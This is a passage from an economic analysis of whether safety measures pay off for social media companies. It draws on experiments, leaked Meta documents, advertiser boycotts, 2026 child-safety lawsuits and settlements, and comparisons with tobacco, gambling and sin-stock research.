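People may also stay on a platform because their friends do. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,000 American college students said how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Some would later receive a real offer based on their answers, which gave the students a reason to answer honestly. The researchers then asked the students what it would be worth to them if all the participants at their university deactivated their accounts together.

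| Average for current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leaving when the researchers also ask other students to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participating students leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user in this group would therefore pay $24 for everyone to leave but would have to be paid $55 to leave on their own. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) call this a trap because people use a product they would prefer did not exist. Among users who felt this way, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

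The evidence that users feel trapped is less consistent than the average payment suggests, and it comes from students, who are not typical users. About 60% of the students on TikTok would have benefited from everyone leaving for four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it.

The trap is a serious problem for the strong version of the claim that safety pays. A safer platform can't win over these students just by being better, because any student who moved alone would still lose contact with friends. An established platform can also gain by making things worse for people who don't use it. Bursztyn and colleagues note that TikTok hides comments and X hides full threads from people without accounts. Some of the researchers have a commercial interest in the problem, because they founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together.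 They accept that nobody knows whether such services will catch on.

### What short experiments miss

A cleaner platform might earn less from each user a day but keep its users longer. Suppose a fifth of a platform's users leave each year, so the average user stays five years. If hiding toxic posts cut advertising revenue per user by 27%, the average stay would have to rise to nearly seven years to make up for it, even before discounting later income. That means the share leaving each year would have to fall from 20% to about 14.6%. In a six-week experiment with 391 people, a drop of that size would mean only two or three fewer departures, too few to distinguish from chance.

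The browser experiment also included only people who already used social media, so it could not show whether reducing abuse would bring back people who had left because of it. It changed only the participants' feeds, while everyone else on the platform went on seeing and writing toxic posts. Seeing toxic posts leads people to write more of them, so reducing them across the whole platform would probably make it more pleasant than the experiment did. But some users may come for the arguments, and engagement fell most among those who had been seeing the most toxic content.

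The experiment also couldn't show how advertisers would respond, since none of them knew about it. They might pay more to appear on a cleaner platform. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, many advertisers worried about the posts their advertisements might appear beside. The average price of a thousand advertisements there fell from $1.75 that year to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers may not respond much to toxicity. But the price doesn't show how many advertisements Twitter sold, so its revenue could have stayed low even after the price recovered. The researchers also cite evidence that advertisers often don't know when their advertisements appear near misinformation, which would make it hard for them to reward a cleaner platform. Platforms could answer these questions much better than outside researchers,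 because they can see what each advertiser pays and can test changes on millions of users, as Meta has done internally.

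## What did social media companies do when safety cost them revenue?

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has measured what several safeguards would cost it. Leaked documents record some of the results and whether managers accepted the loss, though Meta disputes many of the conclusions reporters have drawn from the documents.

### The 2018 feed change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but thought the change would help the business in the long term. Later that month, Facebook (2018) reported that earlier changes, made in late 2017 and including showing fewer viral videos, had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day. That was about 5% of all time on the site, according to WGBH (2018), or roughly two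 minutes a day for each daily user.

The lost time did not visibly reduce revenue. Facebook's advertising revenue that quarter was 48% higher than a year earlier, and an analyst quoted in Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage* said average revenue per advertisement had risen a lot. But Facebook's daily audience in the United States and Canada shrank for the first time.

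Facebook also had a commercial motive for the feed change. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used internal documents to show that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. An employee said in a training video that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them," which is close to the claim that safety pays.

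The new system gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a significant comment, with adjustments for how well the people knew each other. Before those adjustments, a post that 100 people liked scored 100 points, while one that provoked ten people into long, angry comments scored 300. In tests that August, people spent less time on Facebook, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using it each day mostly improved. The change therefore helped the business, but Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it spread further. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative.

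Facebook staff proposed that the company stop boosting posts that long chains of people were likely to reshare. The company did this for health and civic information in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then asked to extend the change. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI stands for "meaningful social interactions", which Facebook measured in points.

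Facebook vice-president Lars Backstrom replied that any algorithm risks promoting content that harms some users. In 2021 the company began expanding tests that gave less weight to comments and shares on political posts. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's head of global affairs, accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotations and said that some proposed fixes do more harm than good. That may be true of many proposals, but according to Stepanov, the objection to this proposal was that people might interact less.

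Higher engagement does not always bring in more revenue, however. In February 2018 a Facebook researcher almost entirely turned off the feed's ranking for 0.05% of users. Their engagement dropped significantly and they hid 50% more posts, but Facebook made more money from them as they scrolled, according to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021). Facebook kept the ranking anyway, presumably because it expected people with a worse feed to use the site less in the long run. It was much more willing to give up some immediate revenue to protect engagement than to give up engagement to protect users.

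### The share-price fall of July 2018

On 25 July 2018 Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook was spending so much on security that it would "significantly impact our profitability". The next day its shares fell almost 19%, a loss of nearly $120 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook’s stock tanks on lower earnings and guidance* (2018). The security spending was one of several pieces of bad news that investors had received at once, so an event study can't isolate its effect on the share price.

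The transcript of Facebook's *Second Quarter 2018 Results Conference Call* (2018) suggests that safety was only part of the reason the company expected slower revenue growth. David Wehner, its finance chief, warned that growth would slow sharply in each of the next two quarters. He blamed exchange rates, the promotion of Stories (a format that earned less from advertising) and one protective measure, new privacy choices for users.

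Wehner also expected the operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, to fall from 44% to the mid-30s over several years. A 35% margin on that quarter's revenue of $13.2 billion would have cut operating profit by about a fifth. Safety was one reason for the higher costs, along with product development, data centres, virtual reality, marketing and video. But Wehner left his 2018 cost forecast unchanged, and Zuckerberg had warned about security spending on earlier calls, so investors already knew about much of it.

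Analysts emphasised the slowdown in revenue. One told Lever (2018, *Facebook's reality check sends stock reeling*) that Facebook had hit a "wall" in advertising growth. Another said that such a large company was bound to slow down, but also that it had to hire people to filter content because its AI wasn't good enough. Safety spending probably explains less than half of the fall in the share price. Zuckerberg said in his defence that he ran the company "for the long term, not for the next quarter".

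Twitter made a similar choice that summer. It told shareholders that it was putting the health of the platform ahead of changes that might make people use it more, according to Forrester's *The Facebook And Twitter Q2 Earnings Story*. Two days after Facebook's results, Twitter reported fewer monthly users and its shares fell by about a fifth. It had been deleting spam accounts, but investors were also worried about its growth, so this fall is no easier to interpret than Facebook's.

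### Demoting posts that were "bad for the world"

A 2020 test shows more clearly how Facebook weighed safety against use. The company asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and found that they were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. Engineers then trained an algorithm to predict which posts users would call bad and show those posts less prominently.

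*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that the first version reduced objectionable content, but people opened Facebook less often. The internal summary called the results good except for this drop, which "motivated us to try a different approach". Facebook approved a second version, which demoted more posts but less strongly. It left more objectionable content in people's feeds and did not reduce how often they visited or how long they stayed.

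Facebook's spokesman, Joe Osborne, replied that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. Other considerations did matter. Some executives blocked a plan to tell people when they had interacted with false news, because they feared most of the notifications would go to people who shared stories from right-wing sites. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, disputed that account and said the tool had been less effective than hoped.

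Even so, Facebook compared a more protective and a less protective version of the same measure and adopted the one that did not reduce use. This result fits the weak version of the safety-pays claim, since some protection costs a platform nothing. Under the strong version, Facebook would have wanted the more protective feed because it would attract users from rivals. In these tests that feed reduced use instead, at least in the short run, and outside researchers later found the same effect when they hid toxic posts.

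### Scam advertising

Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, according to a November 2025 Reuters report (reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Meta banned advertisers only if its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged higher ad rates to suspected scammers below that threshold, which discouraged some of them but also raised what Meta earned from those who stayed.

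Meta also limited how much revenue the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could cost it. In the first half of 2025, the limit was 0.15% of total revenue, about $135 million. If banned advertisements still supplied 10% of revenue, the team could have removed only about 1.5% of that income before reaching the limit. Income lost from blocking legitimate advertisements by mistake also counted toward the limit, so any such mistakes left the team less room to remove banned ones.

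Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he gave no corrected figure. He also said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen 58% in 18 months. Meta was willing to lose some of its revenue from scams and other banned advertising, but only gradually. It planned to reduce their share of its total revenue from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027.

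Meta's experience in China suggests that it could have acted faster against banned advertisements. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue that came from these advertisements from 19% to 9%. After Mark Zuckerberg became involved, Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

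Meta could also have checked the identity of every advertiser. Its staff estimated that this would cost about $2 billion to set up and might reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion based on 2024 revenue. They expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam advertising. A November 2024 document recorded a decision to act only in response to impending regulation, though Stone denied that this was company policy.

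Taiwan threatened a fine of $180,000 for every scam advertisement from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines could exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta quickly complied. Taiwan's government says that investment scam advertisements fell by 96%, though it had introduced other measures too. But Meta's systems showed many of the blocked advertisements to people in other countries instead, which moved revenue and some of the harm to those countries.

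Google announced in 2020 that it would verify all its advertisers, and says it has now checked more than 90% of them. An internal Meta review concluded that scammers found it easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google. Meta's staff worried about Google's decision because it was changing what regulators expected, not because of pressure from users. This suggests that users don't strongly reward protection. One reason may be that a person who loses money to a fake investment blames the scammer and keeps using Facebook, where their friends are.

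### The advertisers' boycott of 2020

Advertisers might protect users if users can't easily do it themselves, because platforms depend on their money. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook for a month to protest against its handling of hate speech. Facebook had more than nine million advertisers, according to The New York Times' *More Than 1,000 Companies Boycotted Facebook. Did It Work?*

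Facebook's revenue grew from $18.7 billion in the second quarter to $21.5 billion in the third, which included the boycott and was 22% higher than a year earlier, according to Fortune (2020). In the first three weeks of July, advertising revenue was still 10% higher than a year earlier, the Deccan Herald reported. Many small businesses were moving online because of the pandemic, so revenue might have grown faster without the boycott, but any loss was small.

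Even the largest advertisers had little individual effect on Facebook's revenue. *These big companies have cut the most daily ad dollars* (Abril, 2020) reports that Microsoft made the largest cut, about $166,000 a day in the United States. That is roughly $5 million over July 2020, when Facebook took in about $7 billion. *Facebook hate-speech boycott had little effect on revenue* (Axios, 2020) reports that the 100 biggest spenders supplied 16% of Facebook's revenue. The New York Times cites an estimate that the top 100 spent 12% less that July than the top 100 had a year earlier. If their whole contribution fell by that much, Facebook would have lost about 2% of its revenue for the month.

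Selling ads by auction weakens a boycott further. Facebook auctions each ad space. Suppose three companies bid $10, $9.50 and $9.30 for a space, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. If the top bidder joins a boycott, the price falls from $9.50 to $9.30, so the platform loses only about 2% of its revenue from that space.

Zuckerberg reportedly told employees that the advertisers would be back "soon enough", and most returned. The boycott may still have influenced policy by embarrassing the company. Facebook banned Holocaust denial that October, but it was also facing a US election and pressure from politicians and civil rights groups.

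### Advertisers leave X

After Elon Musk took over Twitter in October 2022, he dismissed many of the staff who policed content. The company's advertising revenue fell 66%, from $1,076 million in the second quarter of 2022 to $367 million in the same quarter of 2026. MediaPost's *Expletive Not Deleted* (2026), an opinion piece, links the decline to Musk abandoning most of the measures that had kept advertisements away from offensive posts.

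X's revenue has still not recovered, although the average price of an advertisement on X had by 2024. Monitor's *X le še bleda senca Twitterja* (2026) puts revenue at $710 million in the first half of 2026, down from $870 million a year earlier. The company blamed its move to a new advertising system, but Monitor points out that X's finance chief had also credited the new system with the growth in revenue since the previous quarter.

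Twitter was more vulnerable than Facebook to losing advertisers because it depended on large companies. Before the takeover, about 85% of its advertising revenue came from campaigns that promote a brand's image, which companies can easily run elsewhere. Many of Facebook's advertisers are small businesses that track the sales each advertisement brings in. A shop that gets a third of its orders through Facebook would lose customers if it left.

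Companies left X because of Musk's own decisions and statements as well as hateful posts. Soon after he took over, X let anyone buy the tick that had marked verified accounts, and an account impersonating the drug company Eli Lilly announced that insulin was free. In November 2023 Musk endorsed an antisemitic post, and a campaign group published screenshots of large companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi content. IBM, Apple and Disney stopped advertising within days. Musk then publicly insulted the advertisers who had left, and X later sued some of them. A platform with equally harmful posts but a more tactful owner would probably have lost less revenue.

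### Why brands protect themselves first

Advertisers have much more reason to object to visible, offensive content than to compulsive use. They pay for attention and hope people will associate their names with something pleasant. A car company whose advertisement appears beside a swastika may end up in the news. If the same advertisement reaches a teenager who is still scrolling at three in the morning, nobody outside the family will know, and the company gains another viewer.

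Platforms can also satisfy advertisers without protecting users. They can stop showing ads next to a hateful post but leave the post up, so its target still sees the abuse. This costs the platform less than deleting the post if the post keeps people scrolling.

Meta similarly prioritized scams that threatened its revenue. In 2022 it told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because these scams could upset public figures and advertisers. Other scams were a lower priority, even though they could ruin their victims. By 2023, layoffs had eliminated the team that handled brands' complaints, so even the brands had limited protection.

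*Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (2021) presents an economic model of a platform funded by advertising. The platform wants the largest possible audience, so it moderates content when doing so enlarges that audience and may not moderate at all otherwise. Advertisers who care about their image give it another reason to moderate, but only for content that embarrasses them.

### Companies that chose protection

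#### Pinterest

Pinterest, where people collect pictures such as recipes and furniture, has made safety part of its strategy. Its chief executive, Bill Ready, promotes the platform as a more positive alternative to other social media. Pinterest banned weight-loss advertisements in 2021 and made accounts private for users under 16 in 2023. It also says it ranks posts partly by whether people save them and how they answer surveys, instead of relying on how long people look at them.

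Pinterest has grown under this strategy. It had 619 million monthly users at the end of 2025, 12% more than a year earlier, and its revenue for the year rose 16% to $4.2 billion. In February 2026 it forecast revenue growth of 11% to 14% for the first quarter. Pinterest says that more than half of its users are from Generation Z, born from the late 1990s onwards, so private accounts for younger teenagers evidently did not drive young people away. But Pinterest has not outcompeted Meta, its less cautious rival, whose revenue grew 22% in 2025 and was almost 50 times as large.

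Pinterest also loses less revenue by discouraging arguments than Facebook would. People planning a new kitchen aren't looking for an argument, and advertisers value people who are about to buy something. Pinterest also faced legal pressure, at least after its 2021 advertising ban. In 2022 a London coroner found that material on Instagram and Pinterest had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl, and a Pinterest executive admitted that the site had not been safe when she used it. Britain and several American states were also preparing or enforcing rules on children's use of online services.

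#### Instagram's teenage accounts

In September 2024 Instagram began moving teenagers into accounts that are private by default, restrict who can message them, filter sensitive content and silence notifications at night. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said he expected the change to reduce teenagers' use of the app and slow its growth among them.

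By April 2025 Meta had moved 54 million teenagers into these accounts, and reported that 97% of those aged 13 to 15 had kept the default restrictions. Most of them could not remove the restrictions without asking a parent, so the figure doesn't show that they liked them. Meta has not published how much time teenagers spent on Instagram before and after the change. Its total revenue reached $201 billion in 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 it was about a third higher than a year earlier. But teenagers supply very little of that revenue, so Meta could have lost many of them without a visible effect on the total.

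It is also unclear how much the accounts protect teenagers. In September 2025, Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, and a group of academic researchers tested 47 of Instagram's teen safety features and found that only eight worked fully. Meta called their report misleading.

Instagram introduced the accounts under heavy legal pressure. In October 2023, more than 40 American states sued Meta over harm to young users. In July 2024, the Senate passed a children's online safety bill, which a House committee was due to consider the day after Instagram announced the accounts. The accounts are therefore poor evidence of what Meta would have done for commercial reasons.

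#### Roblox's age checks

Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, made the costliest change of the three. In January 2026 it began requiring users around the world to pass an age check before they could chat. Most let software estimate their age from a video of their face. Roblox then limits their chats mainly to people of a similar age.

Roblox's revenue rose 36% to $4.9 billion in 2025, and it had 144 million daily users in the last quarter, 69% more than a year earlier. In the first quarter of 2026, daily users fell to 132 million. Revenue that quarter was still 39% higher than a year earlier, but Roblox cut its forecast for 2026 growth in bookings, the amount users spend on the platform, from between 22% and 26% to between 8% and 12%. Based on 2025 bookings of $6.8 billion, that lowered the midpoint of the forecast by almost $1 billion. Roblox gave the age checks as one of the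 reasons for the cut, and its shares fell sharply.

The age checks don't account for all of this. A few very popular games had enlarged Roblox's audience in 2025, and some of those players would have left anyway. But chatting with friends is part of what keeps people playing, so making it harder would predictably reduce use. Roblox says a safer platform will be better for its business in the long term. That may be true, but we can't tell from one early quarter.

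Roblox also acted under pressure. Louisiana, Kentucky and Texas sued it in 2025, as did many families who said adults had used the platform to groom their children. Australia's online safety regulator had also pressed it to keep adults from contacting children. Despite these lawsuits, other companies hesitated to impose similar checks. Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, announced its own in February 2026, then postponed the worldwide launch within weeks after users protested.

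## Do lawsuits, regulators and investors make harm unprofitable in the end?

Defenders of the claim that safety pays can still argue that lawsuits, fines and wary investors eventually make exploitation unprofitable. This is true only if the resulting losses outweigh the profit made in the meantime. Even a large loss may not outweigh that profit if it is unlikely or comes much later.

### The expected penalty

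Suppose a harmful feature earns a company an extra *G* a year. After *T* years there is a probability *p* that a court will hold the company liable and order it to pay damages *D*. If the company discounts future money at a rate *r*, the feature is unprofitable when

*pD*/(1 + *r*)^*T* > *G* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*T*))/*r*

The left side is the expected penalty and the right side is the extra profit up to that date, both discounted to today's value.

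If the feature adds $100 million a year in profit and the company faces a 25% chance of paying $2 billion in damages after ten years, the expected damages are $500 million. At a 10% discount rate, those expected damages are worth $193 million today, while the ten years of profit are worth $614 million. The feature is still profitable, even though the damages would be twice its total profit. To cancel the gain, the damages would have to be about $6.4 billion or the chance of liability 80%.

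The timing of a penalty matters as much as its size. If the same lawsuit took three years, the expected penalty would be worth $376 million and the profit only $249 million, so the feature would lose money. This calculation leaves out legal fees and lost sales, which add to the cost of causing harm. It also ignores that managers may have left with their bonuses before the company has to pay.

### Who paid for the tobacco settlement?

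Smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954, but until the mid-1990s no company had paid a smoker any damages. American states then sued to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers, which made it harder for the companies to argue that smokers had chosen the risk. In November 1998 the four largest manufacturers settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to continue paying after that. The other four states had already settled for about $40 billion.

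The tobacco companies raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack as soon as they had signed the 46-state settlement. Americans were buying more than 20 billion packs a year, so the increase was worth about $9 billion a year at first, while the settlement cost an average of $8.2 billion a year. Smokers therefore paid for most or all of it, at least initially.

The companies could pass on the cost because their payments depended on how many cigarettes they sold, so the settlement worked like a tax on each future pack. It raised all the large companies' costs together, so they could all raise prices, whereas a company that must pay a fixed sum for past harm can't recover it by charging more than its rivals. Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer estimated in *The Tobacco Deal* (1998) that an earlier version of the deal would bring the government about $13 billion a year but cost the companies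 only about $1 billion.

*Impacts of the Master Settlement Agreement on the tobacco industry* (Frank Sloan and colleagues, 2004) found that from 1999 to 2002, the companies' profits from American sales rose above their level just before the settlement, and tobacco shares beat all four market indexes used for comparison. The companies lost market share to small manufacturers that had not signed the settlement. The higher prices discouraged smoking, so the settlement probably improved health even though it did little to punish shareholders.

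Investors had feared much worse. Philip Morris's shares lost more than half their value in 1999, as the federal government and others brought new lawsuits. In 2000 a Florida jury ordered the industry to pay $145 billion in punitive damages, but an appeal court overturned the award in 2003. Tobacco shares then beat the American market by a wide margin until about 2017. They lagged for several years after that, as cigarette sales fell faster and Altria lost heavily on Juul.

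Few investments have done better over the long run than American tobacco shares. Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton calculated in the *Credit Suisse Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2015* that these shares returned 14.6% a year from 1900 to 2014, compared with 9.6% for the market as a whole. With dividends reinvested, a dollar put into tobacco in 1900 would have grown to about $6.3 million, compared with roughly $38,000 in the market.

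Delay further weakened the penalty as a deterrent. The settlement came 48 years after researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. At a 10% discount rate, a dollar payable in 48 years is worth about one cent, so a manager in 1950 who foresaw the whole $206 billion would have valued it at no more than about $2 billion.

### Fines for gambling companies

British gambling penalties come much sooner, but they are small. In August 2022 Entain, which owns Ladbrokes and Coral, agreed to pay £17 million, then a record for the Gambling Commission. Entain had let one customer deposit £742,000 in 14 months without properly checking where the money came from. Its underlying profit before interest, tax and depreciation was £993 million that year, so the penalty equalled about six days of profit.

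In March 2023 William Hill's businesses agreed to pay a record £19.2 million. They had let one new customer spend £23,000 in 20 minutes without any checks. The penalty was about 1.1% of the 2023 revenue of their owner, 888, although 888 made a loss that year after paying interest on its debts. The Commission said it had seriously considered suspending William Hill's licence, which would have cost far more than any fine it has imposed. British authorities can impose larger penalties for other offences. In December 2023 Entain agreed to pay £585 million over alleged bribery at its former Turkish business, 34 times its penalty for failing customers.

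Australian penalties have been much heavier. In November 2022 the state of Victoria fined Crown Melbourne A$120 million, mostly for letting people gamble for long periods without a break. This was almost a third of the A$402 million profit that its parent, Crown Resorts, made in its last full financial year before the pandemic. Crown's largest penalty, A$450 million in 2023, exceeded that pre-pandemic profit, but it was for failing to prevent money laundering, not for harming gamblers.

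An official inquiry found Crown unfit to hold its Melbourne licence, but the state let it keep operating under supervision. The investment firm Blackstone then bought the company for A$8.9 billion. Its rival Star, which had similar failings, nearly collapsed and needed a rescue in 2025. Fines contributed to Star's trouble, but so did losing customers and paying for new controls. Regulators can therefore make misconduct ruinous, but they rarely do so through fines alone.

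### The social media trials of 2026

Within two days in March 2026, two American juries found Meta liable for harm to young people. Jurors in New Mexico ordered it to pay $375 million for misleading users about how safe its platforms were for children. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

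American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the woman's lawyers focused on design, including features such as autoplay that can keep people watching longer than they intended. If that approach survives the appeals, it could make engagement itself a legal risk.

In August a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to change how young people use its platforms and to pay another $567 million (Ray, 2026, *Meta Hit With $567 Million Judgment in New Mexico Child Safety Case*). The state's two awards total $942 million, which is less than two days of Meta's revenue.

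Investors reacted much more strongly than these sums would justify. Meta's shares fell about 8% on 26 March, the day after the Los Angeles verdict (Barchart, 2026). Even a 7% fall in a company worth more than $1 trillion is a loss of at least $70 billion, over 180 times what the two juries had awarded. *Investors wary as Meta faces potential wave of litigation* (Varghese and Rooprai, 2026) links the fall to fears that Meta might have to overhaul the design practices behind its advertising business.

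That explanation is plausible, but an event study can't isolate the verdicts' effect. Barchart also blames Meta's restructuring, its heavy capital spending and a market weakened by the conflict between the United States and Iran. iAfrica adds that Meta had delayed its main AI model again.

#### The states' settlement

The largest case was the one the states brought in 2023 over features they said addicted children. A trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled eight days later. It agreed to pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, subject to court approval. The final amount depends on whether TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept similar terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026).

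The protective measures also depend partly on rivals. Users under 18 get a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, and can't use either between midnight and 6 a.m. If the three rivals adopt comparable terms, the limit falls to one hour and the night-time block lengthens to nine. Minnesota describes the limit as a "hard cap", but *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) says a parent can lift it. Meta accepted the stricter limits only if its rivals did too, so it evidently did not expect such limits to win teenagers from them.

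Meta's shares rose about 1% on the day of the settlement, while Snap's fell more than 8% and Alphabet's, Google's parent, fell 1.4%. The News International's *Meta's stock rose after an $18bn settlement* (2026) attributes Meta's rise to investors' relief that the trial was over and that the settlement left its personalised feeds and targeted advertising intact. Snap depends more on teenagers, so its investors had more reason to fear similar terms.

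Meta had said in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure legal experts considered unlikely or impossible (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). But even a 1% chance of losing $1.4 trillion has an expected cost of $14 billion, which is close to the $17 billion Meta agreed to pay. Settling could therefore make sense even if Meta thought it would almost certainly avoid the worst outcome.

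Spread evenly over ten years, the settlement costs Meta $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion a year, or 2% to 3% of its annual profit of more than $60 billion. A better comparison is with what Meta earns from the people it was accused of harming. Amanda Raffoul and colleagues estimated in *Social media platforms generate billions of dollars in annual ad revenue from U.S. youth* (2023) that Instagram made about $4 billion in 2022 from American users aged 13 to 17. The yearly payments would equal 30% to 43% of that revenue, before counting any revenue lost to the time limits. The estimate comes from a model, and Instagram has probably grown since. Still, the settlement could remove much of Meta's profit from American teenagers, even though it is a small share of the company's total profit.

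#### Thousands of cases left

The final bill is still uncertain. More than 3,000 cases are pending in a California group that includes the Los Angeles trial, and more than 3,000 others are pending in a federal group. If 6,000 cases were each worth the $6 million awarded in Los Angeles, the companies would owe $36 billion in total. Many would probably be worth less, because each plaintiff has to prove that a particular feature caused the harm.

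Courts try a few representative cases first so that both sides can estimate the value of the rest. But the next of these cases, due in July, never went to trial, because TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled and the plaintiff then dropped the case against Meta. By early November all four companies had also settled, on confidential terms, two later cases that were due to be tried together. The law professor Gregory Dickinson thinks the companies are settling even cases they might win, to avoid a massive verdict (quoted in Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*). The settlements also keep internal documents out of open court, which makes it harder for later plaintiffs and the public to learn what the companies knew.

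Meta's largest penalty so far concerns privacy. In October 2026 another New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about control of their data. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, arguing that Meta would change only if its share price suffered. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that the shares were trading 2% higher after the announcement. The full penalty is only 1.4% of Meta's $1.8 trillion market value, and investors may expect an appeal court to reduce it. Meta's quarterly results, due the same day, could also have affected the price.

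### Do investors punish harmful companies?

Some pension funds, universities and charities refuse to own shares in companies that sell tobacco, alcohol or gambling. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk's *The Price of Sin* (2009) compared these "sin stocks" with the stocks of similar US companies over about four decades. Pension plans and similar institutions held fewer of the sin stocks, and fewer analysts followed them. The sin stocks returned roughly 3% a year more.

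Hong and Kacperczyk attribute the extra return on harmful companies' shares mainly to many investors refusing to buy them, which lowers the price until the remaining investors find the shares attractive. They also point out that these companies face a greater risk of lawsuits, so part of the extra return may be compensation for that risk.

*Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017), by David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi, challenged the idea that investors earn a special reward for owning such companies. Companies that are highly profitable or expand cautiously have tended to earn higher returns in every industry, and sin stocks often have both traits. The extra return disappeared once Blitz and Fabozzi accounted for these traits.

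This result is the more convincing explanation of the returns, but it offers little support for the view that safety pays. It implies that tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares did well largely because the companies were very profitable despite the harm they caused. Investors don't seem to have earned anything extra for tolerating that harm.

High returns are also a poor measure of whether investors have punished a company. Suppose a company earns £10 a share every year and pays it all to shareholders. If investors want an 8% return, they will pay £125 a share. If many shun the company and the rest demand 10%, the price falls to £100. Existing shareholders lose a fifth of the value of their shares, but anyone who buys at £100 earns 10% a year instead of 8%.

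The company itself is worse off, because it must now sell ten million new shares instead of eight million to raise £1 billion. It should also reject new projects that would return 9%, which it would previously have accepted. High returns can therefore be a sign that a company's capital has become more expensive. Shareholders' returns alone don't show that harm pays, since some of the gain may come from a low purchase price. A successful campaign to make funds sell their shares also offers higher returns to investors who don't care about the harm.

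Divestment probably has little effect on companies. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021) that ethical investors would need to hold more than 80% of all investable wealth to change a shunned company's cost of capital by more than one percentage point. Tobacco companies also need little new capital, since they generate more cash than they can usefully invest. Many use the surplus to buy back their own shares, and a low share price lets them buy more.

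### Are responsible companies more profitable?

Hundreds of studies have compared companies' social responsibility with their financial results. Joshua Margolis, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and James Walsh combined 251 of them in *Does It Pay to Be Good... And Does It Matter?* (2009). The average correlation was 0.13, which means that differences in responsibility account for less than 2% of the differences in financial performance. The correlation was even weaker in the most recent decade of studies.

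*ESG and financial performance* (2015), a later review by Gunnar Friede, Timo Busch and Alexander Bassen, covered more than 2,000 studies. About 90% of them found a "nonnegative" relationship, meaning a positive one or none, between financial performance and how well companies handled environmental, social and governance issues. But the studies count many things as responsibility, such as charitable giving and recycling, that cost a company much less than giving up its most profitable customers.

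Even the small positive correlation doesn't establish that responsibility raises profit, because profitable companies can better afford to be responsible, as Rose's airline study suggested. Sandra Waddock and Samuel Graves found in *The Corporate Social Performance–Financial Performance Link* (1997) that better financial results were followed by higher responsibility scores, and higher scores by better results. Responsibility and profit may each increase the other, but good management could also produce both.

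*Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?* (Flammer, 2015) compares companies whose shareholders narrowly passed proposals for more responsible conduct with companies whose shareholders narrowly rejected them. A company where a proposal gets 51% of the vote should differ little from one where it gets 49%. Shares in the companies that passed proposals rose by about 1.8% relative to shares in those that rejected them, and the companies' later profits were higher too. This is good evidence for the weak version of the safety-pays claim. It may not apply to costlier measures, since shareholders are unlikely to give half their votes to a proposal that would shrink the company's main business.

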